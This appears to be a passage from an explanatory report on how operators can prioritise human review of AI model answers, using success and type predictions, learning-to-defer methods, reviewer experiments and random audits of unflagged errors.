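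Measuring a small gain takes a large sample. If searching corrected 10% of the answers in a group and spoiled 8%, the true gain would be 0.02. With 200 questions, the measured gain would be uncertain by about 0.06 either way, too much to tell whether the true gain exceeds the 0.05 needed to justify searching. With 2,000 questions, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.02. A gain of 0.40, as in the first group, would be obvious with only 50 questions.

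## Deciding what a person should check

An operator can also have people check a model's answers, but a person can check far fewer answers in a day than a search engine can. The operator can use a success prediction to help decide which answers people check first, and a type prediction to help decide how they check them.

### Matching the check to the answer

A reviewer can check a recalled claim, such as the botanist's birth year, against a source. To check a derivation, such as the train fare, the reviewer can follow the model's steps or redo them. If an answer uses both recall and derivation, the reviewer has to check each part separately. For example, to check the number of days between the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification, the reviewer should look up the two dates first and then count, because a correct count from a wrong date still gives a wrong answer.

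*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar problem with a small model that reviewed draft calculations. When the draft had the right input numbers but the wrong result, the model corrected 47 of 48 answers with one review prompt and all 48 with another. When the inputs were wrong too, it corrected only 5 and 6. With a token limit five times as high, it corrected 24 and 31 of these.

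*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well explanations help a reader judge an answer, mostly using AI models as the readers. Rewriting an explanation to point out disagreements with other attempts at the same problem helped on mathematics problems, but not reliably on factual questions. For factual questions, it helped to mark the claims that a stronger model had judged false or unverifiable.

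Following a derivation is usually quicker than redoing it, but a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer that a wrong answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more answers as correct after reading the model's reasoning. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems with 83.6% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With so few students, the difference could be noise, but the explanations didn't help much.

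Checking an answer's steps works better when errors are visible in them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained inconsistencies. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students took nearly 25% less time to check answers to reasoning questions when the answers highlighted the facts they used.

### What an hour of checking finds

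Suppose every check finds the error if there is one, and all errors cost the same.

| | Looking up a fact | Redoing a derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 30% | 50% |
| Checks per hour | 30 | 6 |
| Errors found per hour | 9 | 3 |

The derivations are more likely to be wrong, yet the reviewer finds three times as many errors by checking facts. If *p* is the chance of an error, *h* the harm it would do and *t* the time a check takes, the harm prevented per minute is:

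p × h / t

The order therefore reverses when an error in a derivation does more than three times as much harm as an error in a fact. If it does four times as much, an hour of checking derivations prevents 12 units of harm, while an hour of checking facts prevents 9.

The result also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer notices every wrong fact but only 60% of the wrong derivations, they find 1.8 errors in an hour of checking derivations instead of 3. A wrong derivation would then have to do five times as much harm as a wrong fact to be worth checking first.

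Predicting whether the model will answer each question correctly can further improve the order of checking. Suppose five in eight of the facts have a 45% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 5% chance, which still averages 30%. An hour of checking finds 13.5 errors among the risky facts, 3 among the derivations and 1.5 among the safe facts, so checking them in that order finds errors fastest. Sorting only by the chance of error would put the derivations first, while a person who sorted only by type would check even the safe facts before the derivations.

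Some answers aren't worth checking. With the original figures, a reviewer spends an average of 6.7 minutes to find each wrong fact and 20 minutes to find each wrong derivation. Checking wastes time if an error would take less time than that to deal with later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this calculation. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 to repair it, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes, checking saves time when more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

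Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked answers with a similar formula that also included how easily a reviewer could fix each kind of error. They tested it on 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which reviewers could check 144. Risk alone and the full formula both selected about 40% of the wrong answers. But the full formula selected about 102 errors that could be fixed with the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

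This was a simulation without human reviewers, and it assumed every check took the same effort. The researchers planted the errors, and the kind of error largely determined whether it counted as fixable. The full formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed.

### Learning to defer

An abstention threshold depends only on how likely the model is to be right. In learning to defer, a system also estimates how likely a particular person is to be right, and hands over the case if the person has the better chance. The two rules can disagree, as in these invented cases with an abstention threshold of 70%:

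| Question | Model's chance | Person's chance | Abstention threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The botanist's birth year, with no reference books | 40% | 10% | Decline | Keep |
| The train fare | 60% | 95% | Decline | Hand over |
| A tax rule, with a tax adviser available | 85% | 98% | Keep | Hand over |

If the person could look up the botanist, their chance of answering correctly would rise, and the system should hand over that question too. An operator can also subtract something from the person's chance to account for their time before comparing the two chances.

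Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system when it chooses from a fixed list of answers. They add "defer" to the list as one more option. For each training example, they need the correct answer and the person's answer, and they minimise this loss:

−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

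The first term rewards the system for answering correctly, and the second rewards it for deferring only on examples that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probability the system assigns to each option becomes proportional to that option's chance of being right. If the best answer has a 60% chance and the person has an 80% chance, the system assigns them probabilities of 0.6/1.8 = 33% and 0.8/1.8 = 44%, so it defers.

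Training both parts together also lets a small model specialise. It can do badly on cases the person handles well and use its limited capacity on the others. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) found that models trained this way were more accurate than models trained only to decline, whatever share of cases they handed over.

These methods were built for classifiers, and few operators can retrain a large language model around one reviewer. Operators can instead leave the model as it is and train only the rule that decides which cases to hand over to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this approach with experts who have limited time. In its setup, the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so it has no direct evidence of its errors on the rest.

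Predicting whether a question needs recall or reasoning could help decide what a person should check if people beat the model by more on one type of question than on the other. The operator would have to measure that difference with the same reviewers and tools.

### Experiments with real reviewers

The most detailed recent experiment supports sending people the answers on which an AI is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and paid online workers rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. The AI, which could search the web, rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

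| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People reviewed only 15% of the sentences, but several people rated each one. Individual raters were 75.1% accurate on the full set, so an operator with one reviewer per answer should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly favours the combination.

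Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the raters who saw the evidence took part later and some had done the task before. When ratings with and without the evidence were collected over the same period, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a final round, when the raters were more experienced, the evidence no longer helped.

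Showing people the AI's verdict together with its reasoning made them less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Search results and quotations did not have this effect. A reviewer should therefore see the sources for a recalled claim before any verdict on it.

Warnings about uncertainty don't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without warnings and 61.7–64.8% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a score for each step of the argument made them search the web less, on 25% of questions instead of 34%.

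Highlights worked better for professional translators. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations. Translators who saw possible errors highlighted corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors, but the highlights did not consistently save time. The study had only three translators per condition in each language, and the translations came from a specialised model rather than a chatbot.

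Doctors can miss many errors in the AI drafts they approve. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 80% of the doctors said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Editing drafts may also take doctors longer than writing their own replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

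There is less evidence on whether flagging some answers makes people trust the others too much. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes the "implied truth effect", in which people overestimate the accuracy of content without a warning. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The translation experiment offers some indirect support for this concern, because English-to-Dutch translators who saw highlights did not edit more but concentrated their edits on the highlighted text.

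Using a model may not be enough to correct misplaced trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people changed how much they relied on a model only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

### A trial of routing by type

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have chosen what a person checks based on whether a question needs recall or reasoning. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* makes the closest proposal, which is to focus human checks on the steps a medical research tool does worst, such as extracting numbers from trials.

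A trial could use one model's answers to a mix of recall, reasoning and mixed questions with known answers. Before the model answered each question, the researchers would record a success prediction and a type prediction. They would then randomly assign reviewers to one of three queues and give each reviewer an hour:

| Queue | How it orders the answers |
|---|---|
| Confidence | By predicted chance of error |
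| Confidence and type | By predicted chance of error, divided by the usual checking time for the predicted type |
| Confidence and length | By predicted chance of error, divided by a checking time estimated from the length of the question and answer |

The third queue is needed because type may be useful only as a rough guide to how long a check takes, and length might be just as good a guide. Half the reviewers in each group would also see the predicted type and advice on checking answers of that type, while the others would get general advice. Without this split, the trial couldn't separate the benefit of a better order from the benefit of better instructions.

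The main result would be the number of errors corrected per hour, weighted by harm. The researchers should also count the correct answers that reviewers made wrong and the errors they left in answers near the bottom of the queue. If reviewers corrected an average of six errors an hour, with a standard deviation of three, 63 reviewers per queue would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 errors an hour between two queues.

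### Confident errors that nobody flags

The most serious failure is a wrong recalled fact that the system scores as safe, such as the birth year Mistral 7B gave for A. A. Milne. Improving the review queue won't help if the wrong answer is never added to it. Sampling several answers may not help either, because a model can repeat the same false claim every time. *SpanUQ* found that uncertainty scores based on agreement are lowest for these repeated errors.

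Unflagged answers can contain more errors in total than flagged ones, even at a lower error rate, because there are many more of them. The accuracies published by Jain and colleagues imply that the AI wrongly rated about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people didn't check. Even in the best combination of AI and human ratings, these made up about three quarters of the remaining errors. The AI was searching the web rather than relying on memory, but the same arithmetic applies to recall.

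A random audit can estimate the error rate among unflagged answers. Suppose a system leaves 10,000 recall answers unflagged in a month. The operator draws 300 of them at random and has someone check each against a source, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If 6 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, or 200 errors in the month. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 0.7% and 4.3%, or 70 to 430 errors.

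There may be errors even if a person finds none. According to Lijo, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* checks without an error. A limit of 1% takes about 300 clean checks, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Auditing 300 derivations at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so the operator may have to accept a less precise estimate for reasoning questions.

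The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks suspicious answers will miss the convincing errors. The auditor also shouldn't know which answers the system classified as safe, so it helps to mix in some flagged answers and count them separately.

An audit can still underestimate the error rate if the auditor misses errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study of AI-written medical notes in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of cases, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. An operator can measure how much an auditor misses by planting known errors in the sample. If the auditor finds 80% of those, an observed rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.5%.

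The audit in this example would correct only about 3% of the confident errors, since it covers 300 of 10,000 answers. Its main use is to show whether the operator should flag more answers. It also supplies checked results that a system trained to defer would otherwise lack, and gives reviewers the feedback they need to adjust their trust.
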